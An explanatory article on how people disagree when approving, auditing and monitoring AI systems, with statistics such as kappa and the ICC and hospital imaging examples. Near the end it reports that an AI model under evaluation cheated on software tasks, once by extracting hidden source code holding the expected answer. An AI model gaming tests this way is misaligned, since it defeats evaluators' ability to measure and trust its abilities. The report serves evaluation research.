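# Inter-rater variability in decisions about deploying and monitoring AI systems

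## The decisions people make about an AI system in use

Inter-rater variability is the difference between the judgements that people reach about the same material. A rater is anyone who makes such a judgement, such as a doctor reading a scan or a manager working out what an alarm means. Researchers in medicine and psychology have long studied these differences by giving several people the same cases and comparing their answers. An organisation that uses an AI system has to keep judging it, first to decide whether it is good enough to start using and later to decide whether to switch it off. Variability matters here because two qualified people with the same evidence often make different decisions.

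Measurement supplies some of that evidence, though a person still has to interpret it. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US standards agency NIST, counts any type of measurement of a system that is at least partly in operation as monitoring, and calls the field's methods and vocabulary nascent.

### One tool, from approval to retirement

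*AI-support for the detection of intracranial large vessel occlusions* (van Leeuwen, Becks and colleagues, 2023) describes a one-year trial of StrokeViewer, a program that searches brain scans for blockages in large arteries, a cause of stroke that doctors can treat only within a narrow window of time. The radiology department of Radboud University Medical Center in Nijmegen, the Netherlands, began the trial in January 2021 and dropped the program when the trial ended. The software is now old, but a hospital adopting an imaging tool today faces the same decisions.

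| Decision | Who usually decides | What they have to go on |
|---|---|---|
| Approve the tool | A working group of clinicians, imaging leads and technical staff | Regulatory clearance, published studies, a local trial run |
| Set its threshold | The project team, often with the supplier | Past scans with known outcomes; how often the tool flags a case |
| Accept or override an output | The doctor on duty | The scan, the patient's history, the tool's output |
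| Judge an audit | A designated lead or review group | The tool's past outputs beside the right answers, as far as anyone knows them |
| Answer an alarm | The designated lead, then a governance meeting | A change in some monitored rate |
| Grade an incident | The person who reports it, then a review meeting | The case record and the accounts of those involved |
| Suspend or retire the tool | The department's leadership | Audits, incidents, users' opinions, cost |

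After a regulator clears an AI product for sale, each hospital still has to decide whether it works there. The Royal College of Radiologists' *AI deployment fundamentals for medical imaging* (2024) advises British hospitals to set up a working group, log the hazards they foresee and agree on an acceptable level of performance. Each group chooses that level itself, so two hospitals reviewing the same studies can set different ones. The American College of Radiology's *First practice parameter for imaging AI* gives American practices similar advice, including a governance group and on-site acceptance testing. For AI in cardiology, *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* adds a named clinical owner and has the oversight body approve the list of prohibited uses and the route for reporting incidents before anyone switches the tool on.

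Many imaging tools give each scan a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which the score counts as a finding. A lower threshold catches more disease but sends more healthy people for further tests. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) ran a Google system at two London screening services in shadow mode, meaning that it processed live cases but the people making the decisions could not see its outputs. They had chosen the threshold using scans taken around 2016. After about two weeks, the system was marking 11.3% of women for recall at one service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human readers. The team wanted the system's recall rate to exceed the first readers' by no more than two percentage points, so it raised the threshold. This reduced the gap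 to 2.0 points at the first service but only to 5.3 points at the second. Kelly and colleagues leave open whether a service should accept more false alarms to find more cancers, and more data alone would not answer that question.

Once an AI tool is in use, the doctor on duty decides for each patient whether to accept its output or override it. In Nijmegen, doctors first had to decide whether to look at the output at all. They received an email when a result was ready and had to open a web page to see it. Around 40 radiologists and residents (doctors in specialist training) had access. Of those who described their habits, eight used the tool never or rarely, three sometimes, and six often or always. So whether the AI played any part in a patient's diagnosis depended a good deal on who was reading the scan.

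Auditing means scoring past outputs against a reference standard, the answer the auditor treats as correct. In *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026), the Royal College of Radiologists prefers pathology results or the patient's final outcome as the standard, and accepts the radiologist's report or follow-up imaging as a substitute. In Nijmegen, the standard was set by one experienced neuroradiologist, who could see the original diagnosis, later clinical information and the tool's results. Seeing the tool's results is a weakness, because the neuroradiologist was then no longer judging independently of the tool.

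The auditor also decides what to count, so the same year of scans can yield quite different sensitivities even if no one misreads a scan. StrokeViewer found 56 of the 81 blockages that it was meant to find, a sensitivity of 69.1%. It detected five more but put them in the wrong place, and the team scored those as misses. Counting them as hits would have raised the sensitivity to about 75%. Van Leeuwen and colleagues point out that a user who wrongly expected the tool to find blockages in every artery of the brain would have experienced a sensitivity of 51%.

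Between audits, staff watch for drift, a change over time in a system's inputs or performance after deployment. A new scanner, a different mix of patients or a software update can cause it. The Royal College of Radiologists describes a department that ran the same scans through the old and updated versions of a program that measures lung nodules. The two versions gave different nodule counts in 80% of cases. In a hypothetical example from the same guidance, the rate at which an AI tool and radiologists disagree about collapsed lungs rises from 3% to 8% over two audit cycles, which "could prompt" a review of the affected cases and closer monitoring. The guidance also allows extra sampling or temporary suspension when disagreement rises, and tells departments to set their own limits, so much of the decision is left to whoever reads the figure. *High Time for Pathology AI* calls for defined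 warning and stop thresholds, which would narrow that choice.

Real alarms are harder to interpret than the invented one. Kelly and colleagues saw only 73 cancers in 9,266 screens, and the weekly figures varied so much that drift was hard to detect. The human readers had also changed since 2016 and were recalling fewer healthy women. Growing disagreement between a tool and its users may therefore come from a change in the users.

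Someone has to notice an incident before it can be graded. The Royal College of Radiologists counts as an incident any event that caused or almost caused an injury, or that affected a person's treatment or diagnosis. In one of its illustrative cases, a hospital uses an AI tool to move abnormal head scans up the reading queue. A child with a brain haemorrhage waits several hours because the tool is not approved for children and does not prioritise the scan. The radiographer who took the scan noticed the abnormality but assumed that the tool would flag it. One reviewer could classify this as a dangerous AI failure, while another could say that the software stayed within its approval and that the fault lay in staff training. In the example, the department keeps the tool for adults and moves all children's head scans to the top of the queue.

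The last decision is whether to stop using the system. If a product raises an immediate and serious safety concern, the Royal College of Radiologists advises hospitals to stop using it until a remedy is available. Most decisions to stop are probably less urgent, as the one in Nijmegen was. When the department asked users whether the tool should stay after the trial, seven said yes, five said no, three were neutral, and two would have kept it for research or image sharing. The department stopped using it, citing limited sensitivity, fluctuating use, the survey results and a price that its healthcare system did not reimburse. The study had not set out to measure whether the tool made radiologists more accurate, so the department decided without knowing this, and another department could have renewed the contract on the same evidence.

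### Agreement, error and noise

Disagreement among raters is a warning sign, but raters who agree can still be wrong. For example, the Royal College of Radiologists' audit protocol scores a chest X-ray as a correct negative when the AI tool and the radiologist's report both find no collapsed lung. If both missed one, the X-ray is still scored as correct and nobody checks it again, because the expert reviewers examine only the cases where the tool and the report differ.

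*Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, by Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, illustrates the difference between bias and noise with teams of five friends at a shooting arcade. Each team shares a rifle, and each friend fires one shot. One team's shots cluster around the bull's-eye. Another team's shots land systematically off target, which shows bias, an error shared in one direction. Noise is scatter, or unwanted variability in judgements that should be the same. A group of raters can have bias, noise or both.

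The two combine in a simple way. Daniel Kahneman, the psychologist among the three, explained it to Nesterak, in *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Here bias is the average error and noise is the standard deviation of the errors. Each rater's error is b + d, where b is the group's average error and d is the rater's distance from that average. The square of the error is b² + 2bd + d². When we average over all the raters, the middle term vanishes because distances above and below the average cancel out. The mean squared error is therefore b² plus the average of d², which is bias squared plus noise squared.

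In an invented example, three raters score the severity of one AI error as 4, 6 and 8 on a scale from 0 to 10, and the true severity is 5. Their errors are −1, +1 and +3, with squares 1, 1 and 9, so the mean squared error is 3.67. The average error is +1, and its square contributes 1 to that total. The scores lie 2, 0 and 2 points from their own average of 6, and the mean of those squared distances contributes the other 2.67. The scatter therefore adds more to the error than the shared tendency to score too high, and removing it would reduce the error even if the bias remained. Kahneman suspected that this is the situation in many organisations. The identity gives equal weight to scores that are too high and too low. In a stroke unit, where a missed blockage can do more harm than a false alarm, the smallest squared error may not mean the least harm.

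Bias can show in a single decision, as when an employer turns down a candidate because she is a woman, but noise shows only across several judgements of the same thing. A noise audit measures noise by having several raters independently judge the same cases, and this works even when nobody knows the right answer. Executives at an insurance company expected their underwriters to differ by about 10% when pricing the same risk, but an audit found that they differed by around 55%. A hospital that has never run a noise audit on its own staff may underestimate their disagreement by just as much.

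### Three kinds of noise

*How noisy is your company*, in strategy+business, summarises the three kinds of noise that Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein distinguish. Level noise is variability in raters' averages, which arises because some raters are harsher than others overall. Pattern noise is variability in how raters respond to particular cases, so that they rank the cases differently. Occasion noise, also called intra-rater variability, is variability within one person, as when a radiologist reads the same mammogram differently on different days. All three appear in the following invented scores, where three raters grade four errors by a stroke-detection tool from 0 (trivial) to 10 (grave).

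| Rater | Missed blockage | Blockage marked in the wrong place | False alarm | Result two hours late | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| B | 10 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 7 |
| C | 4 | 2 | 8 | 6 | 5 |
| A, four weeks later | 6 | 7 | 4 | 3 | 5 |

Rater B scores every error two points higher than Rater A but ranks them in the same order, which is level noise. Rater C has the same average as Rater A but rates the false alarm as the worst of the four errors, while Rater A rates the missed blockage as the worst. This is pattern noise. Four weeks later, Rater A still averages 5 but now rates the misplaced blockage as worse than the missed one, which is occasion noise. Without this second round, nobody could tell whether Rater C consistently judges false alarms more harshly or only did so that day. Statistics such as Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, summarize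 tables like this in a single number.

Suppose the hospital refers any error graded 7 or higher to a meeting that can suspend the tool. Rater B refers two errors, the missed blockage and the misplaced one. Rater A refers only the missed blockage at first, and only the misplaced blockage a month later. Rater C refers only the false alarm. A manager who counted referrals would wrongly conclude that Raters A and C agreed, because each referred one error.

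Whether a faulty AI system stays in use can depend on who was on duty when the evidence arrived. This inconsistency does more damage than inconsistency in reading a single scan, because a misjudged scan affects one patient, while dismissing an alarm or grading a serious error as minor leaves the tool running for everyone who comes after. That can mean many patients. StrokeViewer analysed 1,031 brain scans in its one year at Nijmegen.

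Some disagreement is legitimate, and the definition of noise allows for this by covering only unwanted variability. Kahneman told Nesterak that noise audits suit people who do interchangeable jobs, such as the doctors in one emergency department, because the organisation wants their judgments to be consistent. Members of a team chosen for their different expertise, by contrast, ought to notice different things. If Rater C runs the ward that has to deal with every false alarm, those high scores may reflect information that the radiologists lack. The two Nijmegen users who wanted to keep StrokeViewer for research or image sharing were also judging it for a different purpose from colleagues who assessed it as a diagnostic aid.

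## Measuring how far decision-makers disagree

To measure how much its staff disagree about an AI tool, a hospital needs at least two judgements of the same thing, or a substitute for the second. Four study designs meet this need, and their costs differ widely.

| Design | When it is possible | What it shows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise audit | Everyone who makes the decision can judge the same case files | How far colleagues differ on each case | How they behave on live cases, where they may take more or less care |
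| Double review of a random sample | Past outputs are on file and a second person has time to judge some of them | How often another reviewer would have reached a different verdict in ordinary work | Staff other than the two reviewers |
| Planted duplicates | One person works through a long series of similar records | How often a rater repeats their own verdict | Mistakes that the rater makes every time |
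| Comparison of ordinary records | Each case has had only one decision-maker | Differences in rates between people, or types of case that experts treat alike | Disagreement on any particular case |

### Giving everyone the same cases

In Conversable Economist's *Bias Has Been Overestimated at the Expense of Noise* (2019), Kahneman describes a noise audit in which about 50 insurance underwriters read realistic files on financial firms seeking cover against fraud and put a dollar value on each. He measured the disagreement between two underwriters by dividing the difference between their premiums by the average of the two. For example, Insurance Thought Leadership's *Our Big Problem* mentions quotes of $9,500 and $16,700, which differ by $7,200 and average $13,100, giving the audit's figure of 55%. Claims adjusters at the same company disagreed a little less, with a median difference of 43%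 according to strategy+business.

High and low quotes do not balance out, because the low quote may win business at a loss while the high one sends a customer to a competitor. Similarly, a reviewer who suspends a sound AI tool does not make up for a colleague who leaves a faulty one running.

In the Harvard Business Review article *Noise*, Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues (2016) describe audits they ran at two financial services organisations. Managers wrote several realistic case files. About 70 professionals in one organisation and 50 in the other each spent half a day setting dollar amounts for two to four files, as they would at work. Everyone did the exercise on the same day so that word could not spread, and the organisers did not tell participants that the study was about consistency, in case they conferred.

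The executives expected differences of 5% to 10%. Two employees differed by an average of 48% in the first organisation (34% to 62% across six cases) and 60% in the second (46% to 70% across four). Among people with at least five years in the job, the averages were 46% and 62%, so experience had almost no effect. These figures are averages from organisations the article does not name, and should be kept separate from the median of 55%.

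A percentage of this kind can be converted into the noise term of the error equation. If judgements follow a bell curve, two of them differ by about 1.13 standard deviations on average, so an average difference of 48% means a standard deviation of roughly 40% of the typical judgement.

For an AI system, the case file could be a monitoring chart showing the tool and the radiologists disagreeing more and more often, along with whatever else the designated lead would normally have. Each lead writes down "carry on", "investigate" or "suspend" without consulting the others. Kahneman and his co-authors want respected members of the team to compile the files and to cover the usual range of problems, partly because executives find it harder to dismiss bad results from a study that their own people built. With only two to four files per person, an audit gives little evidence of whether a particular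 employee is harsh in general or only on those files.

### Reviewing a random sample twice

Double review needs less organisation because the material already exists. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rated twenty mechanisms for governing AI models while they are running, on a scale from 1 (currently deployable) to 4 (speculative). An engineer then independently rated seven of them, which Ansari had drawn at random before looking at anyone's ratings. Ansari sealed his own scores and sent the engineer only the scale, the rules and a description of each mechanism. The two gave the same rating to five mechanisms and differed by one point on the other two.

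Random selection matters because difficult cases produce more disagreement than ordinary ones. Under the Royal College of Radiologists' audit protocol, disputed X-rays go to experts. A hospital that measured its experts' agreement only on those X-rays would probably underestimate agreement across its work as a whole. The second reviewer also has to work blind, unlike the neuroradiologist in Nijmegen.

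Ansari chose an engineer from another field to test whether the descriptions were clear enough for someone without his background knowledge. A hospital that wants to know whether its duty doctors are interchangeable should instead take the second reviewer from the same rota.

### Showing someone the same case again

Planted duplicates measure intra-rater variability, and they work even where an organisation has only one reviewer. Verboven, Berrevoets and colleagues (2020), in *Autoencoders for Strategic Decision Support*, asked ten experts at a human-resources company to label records of employees and employers as normal or as outliers, with "undecided" as a third option. Nine employee records and five employer records appeared twice. The score is simple:

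consistency = duplicates given the same label both times / all duplicates

The experts repeated their label for 71% of the employee duplicates and 60% of the employer duplicates. For each of the fourteen records, at least one expert changed their label. The experts were also poor judges of their own reliability, since on average they found the employer records easier but labeled them less consistently.

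Verboven and colleagues compare these rates with the 50% they would expect from random labelling. That benchmark is too low if one label is much more common than the other. An expert who labelled records at random but called 80% of them normal would give a record the same label twice 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). Part of the 71% could therefore reflect a tendency to label records "normal".

People in other professions are no more consistent. Kahneman and his co-authors note that software developers' estimates of the time needed for the same task differed by 71% on average between two days, and that pathologists' two assessments of the same biopsies had a correlation of only 0.61.

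Duplicates also help to explain disagreement between people. Suppose that one rater would call a given output harmful with probability p and another with probability q, and that each judges it afresh every time. The first rater repeats a verdict with probability p² + (1 − p)², and the second with probability q² + (1 − q)². They match each other with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). The average of the two self-agreement rates exceeds the match rate by (p − q)². With p = 0.9 and q = 0.5, the raters agree with themselves 66% of the time on average and with each other 50% of the time. Of the 50% of cases where they disagree with each other, 16 points come from a lasting difference between them and 34 from each rater's own inconsistency. People remember striking cases, so the duplicates should be ordinary and spaced well apart.

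### When each case has only one decision-maker

Most organisations have thousands of past decisions and no second opinion on any of them. They can still learn something by comparing decision-makers' rates if cases were assigned at random. Suppose that two doctors each receive 400 randomly assigned alerts from an AI tool, and one overrides 20% of them while the other overrides 35%. The standard error of the difference is about 3 percentage points, so a gap of 15 points is unlikely to be due to chance. If both doctors had seen the same alerts and overridden them at these rates, they would have disagreed on at least 15% of them, and on up to 55% if they never overrode the same alert. Equal rates would not show that the doctors agree, since two doctors who each override 20% may be overriding entirely different alerts.

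Cases are seldom assigned at random, however. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2021) studied a hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, that records about 15,000 calls a year reporting possible child abuse or neglect. For each call, one worker decides whether an investigation is needed. Workers on different shifts receive different sorts of calls, so a worker with a high investigation rate may simply have had more serious cases.

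The researchers train a model on past records to predict the probability that a call worker will send a case for investigation. They then select cases where that probability is very high or very low, say above 95% or below 5%. If the model is well calibrated, workers made the predicted decision in at least 95% of those cases. If cases were assigned to workers at random, this would already suggest that different workers treat such cases alike.

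If cases aren't assigned at random, one worker might have handled nearly all the cases of a certain type, and the model would have learned only that person's habits for those cases. De-Arteaga and colleagues therefore estimate how much each prediction would change if the model gave slightly more weight to one worker's past decisions. They accept a prediction as a sign of consistency if many workers influence it and nearly all of them move it in the same direction, or if no single worker can change it noticeably.

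To measure how widely influence is spread, the researchers rank the experts from most to least influential and average the ranks, weighting each by that expert's influence. With 20 experts, the average is 10.5 if all have equal influence and 1 if one expert has all of it. In simulations with 20 experts, they required an average above 6 and at least 95% of the influence in the predicted direction.

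The method can detect agreement among workers but not disagreement. When the model fails to predict a decision, the workers may be inconsistent, but the model may also be poor, or the database may lack something the caller said. De-Arteaga and colleagues therefore make no claim about cases outside the consistent group.

Experts who agree may also all be wrong. The researchers tested this with simulated decisions about which emergency patients needed priority. They trained one model on the experts' decisions in cases where those were consistent, and on hospital outcomes in the other cases. It scored about 0.86 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is a perfect ranking of patients, compared with 0.80 for a model trained on outcomes alone. When they made every simulated expert turn away all women, the first model's score fell to 0.60. A hospital that used this method to check its override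 decisions would need other evidence that its staff's shared habits were good.

### Percent agreement and Cohen's kappa

Once two people have judged the same cases, the obvious statistic is percent agreement, which McHugh (2012), in *Interrater reliability*, defines as the number of agreements divided by the number of scores. For a choice between "harmful" and "not harmful", let a be the number of outputs that both reviewers call harmful, b and c the numbers that only the first or only the second calls harmful, and d the number that neither does. With n outputs in all:

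percent agreement, pₒ = (a + d) / n

Some of this agreement would occur even if the reviewers paid no attention to the outputs. Cohen's kappa corrects for it by working out how often two people would agree if each handed out verdicts at random at their own usual rate:

chance agreement, pₑ = [(a + b)(a + c) + (c + d)(b + d)] / n²

kappa = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

The numerator is how far the reviewers' agreement exceeded chance, and the denominator is the most it could have exceeded chance. Suppose two reviewers judge 200 outputs of an AI system, in one setting where harmful outputs are rare and in another where they are common.

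| | Harmful outputs rare | Harmful outputs common |
|---|---|---|
| Both say "harmful" | 10 | 90 |
| Only the first reviewer does | 10 | 10 |
| Only the second reviewer does | 10 | 10 |
| Neither does | 170 | 90 |
| Percent agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Chance agreement | 82% | 50% |
| Cohen's kappa (95% interval) | 0.44 (0.21 to 0.68) | 0.80 (0.72 to 0.88) |
| Agreement on "harmful" | 50% | 90% |
| Agreement on "not harmful" | 94% | 90% |

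The reviewers disagree about 20 outputs in each setting, yet kappa is almost twice as high in the second. In the first setting, where harmful outputs are rare, each reviewer flags 10% of outputs. Two people flagging 10% at random would both say "harmful" 1% of the time and both say "not harmful" 81% of the time, so they would agree on 82%. The reviewers agree on 90%, which is 8 of the 18 percentage points available above chance, so kappa is 0.44. In the second setting, each reviewer flags half the outputs and chance agreement is 50%. The same 90% agreement is then 40 of the 50 points available, so kappa is 0.80.

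Critics of kappa object that it understates agreement about rare findings. They also find its idea of chance unrealistic, since reviewers who are unsure do not normally guess at a fixed rate. These are fair complaints about the formula. In this example, though, the low value points to a real problem, which shows up more clearly in the agreement on "harmful" verdicts alone:

agreement on "harmful" = 2a / (2a + b + c)

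This is 20/40, or 50%, so when one reviewer calls an output harmful, there is an even chance that the other called it harmless. The overall figure obscured this because it included the 170 harmless outputs. Some people instead divide the 10 outputs that both reviewers flagged by the 30 that at least one flagged, which gives 33%, so a report should state which formula it uses.

The 95% intervals in the table come from a common approximation:

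kappa ± 1.96 × √[pₒ(1 − pₒ) / n] / (1 − pₑ)

Rare events make kappa imprecise as well as low, because the last term divides by the room left above chance, which is small when events are rare. For a margin of error of 0.10 either way, the reviewers would need almost 1,100 outputs if harmful ones were rare and about 140 if they were common. The 50% agreement on "harmful" is even less precise than the sample of 200 suggests, because it depends only on the 30 outputs that at least one reviewer flagged. Its interval runs from roughly 30% to 70%. An organisation can get a more precise figure by adding suspicious outputs to the sample, but kappa then describes the enriched sample and not everyday work.

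Different patterns of disagreement can also produce nearly the same kappa. Suppose the first reviewer had flagged all 20 disputed outputs and the second none of them. The first would then have flagged 30 outputs in total and the second 10. Percent agreement would still be 90% and agreement on "harmful" still 50%, and kappa would rise only slightly, from 0.44 to 0.46. These statistics alone would not show that one reviewer flags three times as many outputs as the other, which may reflect a different threshold more than a difference in skill.

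### When some disagreements are worse than others

Cohen's kappa treats every disagreement alike. That suits categories without an order, such as types of error. On an ordered scale, such as minor, moderate and severe, a one-step difference is usually less serious than a two-step one, and weighted kappa allows for this:

weighted kappa = 1 − (average weighted disagreement observed) / (average weighted disagreement expected by chance)

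In weighted kappa, agreement has a weight of 0. Linear weights count the steps between two ratings, so a two-step difference has a weight of 2. Quadratic weights square the number of steps, so the same difference has a weight of 4. If every disagreement has a weight of 1, weighted kappa equals ordinary kappa.

Ansari's check shows how much this choice matters. He and the engineer agreed on five mechanisms, rating three of them 1, one 2 and one 3. They disagreed on cryptographic signatures for AI agents' actions and on monitoring a model's written reasoning, both of which Ansari rated 1 and the engineer rated 2. For the monitoring, Ansari took into account that companies already display the reasoning, while the engineer doubted whether anyone could trust it.

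To find the disagreement expected by chance, we pair each of Ansari's seven ratings with each of the engineer's seven and average the weights of the 49 pairs.

| Weights | Observed disagreement | Expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14/49 | 30/49 | 0.53 |
| Linear | 14/49 | 38/49 | 0.63 |
| Quadratic | 14/49 | 54/49 | 0.74 |

The observed disagreement stays at 14/49 (two ratings in seven) because both differences are a single step, and 1 squared is 1. The chance column grows because random pairing would sometimes set a 1 against a 3, a two-step difference that counts as 4 when squared. The heavier weights therefore raise kappa from 0.53 to 0.74, although neither rater changed a rating.

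Ansari committed to quadratic weights before comparing the ratings and reports all three values, which guards against picking the best one afterwards. But with only seven ratings, one change can shift the result substantially. The quadratic value would have been 0.87 if the raters had also agreed about the signatures, and 0.62 if they had differed by one step on one more of the mechanisms that both rated 1. For the unweighted kappa of 0.53, the approximate formula gives an interval that runs from about zero to above 1. Kappa cannot exceed 1, so this mainly shows that the sample is too small for the formula. Ansari treats the check as corroboration of his ratings and warns against reading much into the exact value.

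Weights should reflect the consequences of a disagreement, and equal steps on a scale do not always have equal consequences. If a hospital refers errors graded 7 or higher, the difference between 6 and 7 matters more than the difference between 1 and 4. It is then simpler to convert each grade into "refer" or "don't refer" and measure agreement on those decisions.

### More raters and numerical scores

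Fleiss's kappa extends the idea to three or more raters who sort cases into unordered categories. Each case needs the same number of ratings, though not necessarily from the same people, so it suits a department where any three of ten doctors review each output. It calculates chance agreement from everyone's pooled ratings rather than each person's own rate, so it can differ slightly from Cohen's kappa even with two raters. For Ansari's seven mechanisms, it would be 0.50 instead of 0.53.

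Rare categories affect kappa just as badly. *The development and evaluation of the Patient-Controlled Admission Fidelity Checklist* reports a test in which eight raters applied a checklist to 20 extracts from medical records. One item had 97% agreement but a Fleiss's kappa of 0.027, because nearly every rating was the same and so chance agreement was also about 97%. For five other items, all eight raters gave the same answer for every extract, and the researchers could not calculate kappa because its formula divides zero by zero when the ratings don't vary.

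Krippendorff's alpha is the better choice when some ratings are missing, as they usually are when busy staff review. It works for any number of raters and for categories, ordered grades or numerical scores, provided the analyst chooses a suitable measure of distance between ratings. Like weighted kappa, it is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement.

For numerical scores, such as a severity grade from 0 to 10, researchers often use the intraclass correlation (ICC). It is the share of the variance in the scores that comes from real differences between cases:

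ICC for a single rater = V(cases) / [V(cases) + V(raters) + V(residual)]

ICC for the average of k raters = V(cases) / [V(cases) + (V(raters) + V(residual)) / k]

V(raters) is level noise, and V(residual) mixes pattern noise and occasion noise. The single-rater version applies when one person on duty makes the decision. The version for an average applies only if the organisation actually averages several people's scores, which is a way to reduce noise as well as measure it.

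Rater A scored four errors by a stroke-detection tool as 8, 6, 4 and 2, and Rater B scored them as 10, 8, 6 and 4. The variance between cases is 6.67, the variance between raters is 2, and there is no residual variance because B is always exactly two points higher. The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) is 0.77 for a single rater and 0.87 for the average of the two. Another version of the ICC, which ignores differences in level and measures only whether raters put the cases in the same order with the same spacing, gives 1.00. That would mislead a hospital with a fixed referral grade, because a two-point difference could change whether an error is referred. Adding Rater C, who ranked the errors differently, lowers the single-rater ICC to just below zero.

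An intraclass correlation reported only as "ICC = 0.87" is hard to interpret because the statistic has several forms. *Intraclass correlations (1979)* gives guidance on choosing among six, and Koo and Li (2016), in *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research*, count ten and ask researchers to specify which one they used.

The ICC also depends on how varied the cases are. If the four errors had been half as far apart in severity, with Rater B still two points above Rater A, the single-rater ICC would have been 0.45 instead of 0.77. *Factors contributing to visual intrapartum cardiotocograph interpretation variation among healthcare professionals*, a review of how staff read babies' heart-rate traces during labour, distinguishes agreement, which is how close the scores are to each other, from reliability, which depends on how large the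 differences between raters are compared with the differences between cases. The two-point gap between A and B measures agreement, and the ICC measures reliability. Someone who has to act on a single score will often care more about the gap.

### What to report instead of a label

Many studies describe their kappa value with a word. The most popular scale, which Landis and Koch published in 1977, calls values from 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" and from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial". They offered no evidence for these boundaries. *Inter-rater Reliability of 4-Item Arterial Doppler Waveform Classification System*, a study of how clinicians classify blood-flow patterns, presents both this scale and McHugh's stricter one, which calls 0.40 to 0.59 "weak" and 0.60 to 0.79 "moderate". The kappa of 0.44 for the reviewers of the 200 outputs is therefore "moderate" on the Landis and Koch scale and "weak" on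 McHugh's. Its interval of 0.21 to 0.68 runs from "fair" to "substantial" on the Landis and Koch scale alone. On the same scale, agreement in Ansari's ratings is "moderate" without weights and "substantial" with quadratic weights.

The labels also have a more basic problem, which is that they depend on how common harmful outputs are, even when reviewers are equally accurate. Two reviewers who each judge 85% of harmful outputs and 85% of harmless ones correctly, and who make their mistakes independently, will have a kappa of about 0.49 if half the outputs are harmful, 0.26 if 10% are, and 0.04 if 1% are. Landis and Koch would call these "moderate", "fair" and "slight". A hospital that required "substantial" agreement from its reviewers could fail them simply because its AI tool rarely made serious errors.

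Publishing the full table of reviewers' verdicts is more useful than publishing a summary statistic alone, because readers can then calculate any statistic they like and see whether one reviewer flags far more than the other. The report should also give the agreement on each verdict separately, and kappa or the ICC with its exact version, its weights and a 95% interval. *Inappropriate Prescriptions in Older People*, which tests a Portuguese version of a tool for checking older patients' medicines, reports kappa this way, with separate figures for positive and negative agreement and an interval for each. Its scale for labelling kappas jumps from 0.40 to 0.51, presumably by mistake, so a kappa of 0.44 would have no label. The report should also include the number of cases, how the organisers chose them and what each reviewer could see.

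For the 200 outputs, a manager could write that two reviewers working blind each flagged 20 as harmful but had only ten in common, so the verdict on one output in ten depended on who reviewed it. If the system produced 10,000 similar outputs a month and one person checked each, about 1,000 verdicts would depend on the reviewer.

An organisation can also estimate what such differences cost. Kahneman and colleagues asked executives how much their company would lose if an employee valued a case at $115,000 or $85,000 when the right value was $100,000. Over a year's cases, the estimated losses added up to billions of dollars. The hospital could similarly ask what happens when a reviewer passes a harmful output or blocks a harmless one.

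## Approving a system and choosing its settings

Members of a committee deciding whether to approve an AI system read the published evidence, try the system on sample cases, list what could go wrong, choose the settings and then vote. Their judgements differ at each step, and early differences change the information the committee uses later.

### Appraising the published evidence

A tool that estimates patients' risk of a disease usually comes with studies of its accuracy, and PROBAST, a checklist from 2019, helps reviewers judge whether to believe them. Its 20 questions fall into four domains: how the researchers chose the participants, measured the predictors, defined the outcome and analysed the data. The reviewer rates each domain as having a low, high or unclear risk of bias, meaning a flaw that distorts the tool's apparent accuracy. A study gets a low overall rating only if all four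 domains are rated low, so two reviewers who disagree on a single domain can give the study opposite overall ratings.

Kaiser, Pfahlberg and colleagues (2023), in *Inter-Rater Agreement in Assessing Risk of Bias in Melanoma Prediction Studies*, had six epidemiologists, dermatologists and public health experts apply the checklist to 42 studies of models that predict skin cancer. None of the six had used PROBAST before. They rated the first 20 studies with only its published instructions to help them. Kaiser and colleagues measured agreement with Gwet's AC1, which corrects for chance as kappa does but falls less sharply when one answer dominates. (For the 200 outputs with rare harms, where kappa was 0.44, AC1 would be 0.88.)

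The raters' agreement on the overall rating was 0.071, barely better than chance. Among the domains, they agreed most on the outcome (0.535), probably because melanoma has an established definition and standard diagnostic procedures, and least on the statistical analysis (0.100). Across the fifteen possible pairs of raters, agreement on the overall rating ranged from −0.27 to 0.87.

The group then went through every item in two training sessions, spent two four-hour meetings settling their differences over the first 20 studies, and wrote a manual of decision rules. On the remaining 22 studies, overall agreement rose by 0.405 (95% interval 0.149 to 0.630), to about 0.48. Agreement on the analysis reached only 0.294, and agreement on participants and predictors hardly improved. The study had no untrained comparison group, so practice alone may explain part of the gain. Two hospitals could also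 each train their reviewers well and still disagree with each other, since separate groups may settle on different standards through discussion, as Kaiser and colleagues warn.

Other reviewers have agreed more closely. *Risk prediction models for cognitive impairment*, a review of 19 studies, reports a kappa of 0.78 between two people who applied PROBAST independently. Kaiser and colleagues cite a kappa of only 0.33 for another pair, who appraised models for heart disease. The fifteen melanoma pairs varied so widely that a figure from one pair is weak evidence about the checklist itself. A hospital that relies on such appraisals would learn more by having two of its own reviewers rate the same ten or twenty studies.

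Assessors can also agree about everything they see and still report different results, because they count differently. An evaluation by METR (2026), an organisation that tests the abilities of AI models, is an extreme case. METR gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol software tasks to estimate its 50% time horizon. This is the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. The model often cheated, in one task by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

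METR's standard rule counts cheating attempts as failures, which gives a time horizon of about 11.3 hours (95% interval 5 to 40). Counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours. Discarding them gives 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400, because it leaves no data for several of the longest tasks. A company that had decided to restrict any model with a horizon above 48 hours would restrict this one under either alternative but not under the standard rule, although the model's behaviour was the same in all three calculations. The Nijmegen team faced a milder version of this problem when it counted a blockage marked in the wrong place as a miss.

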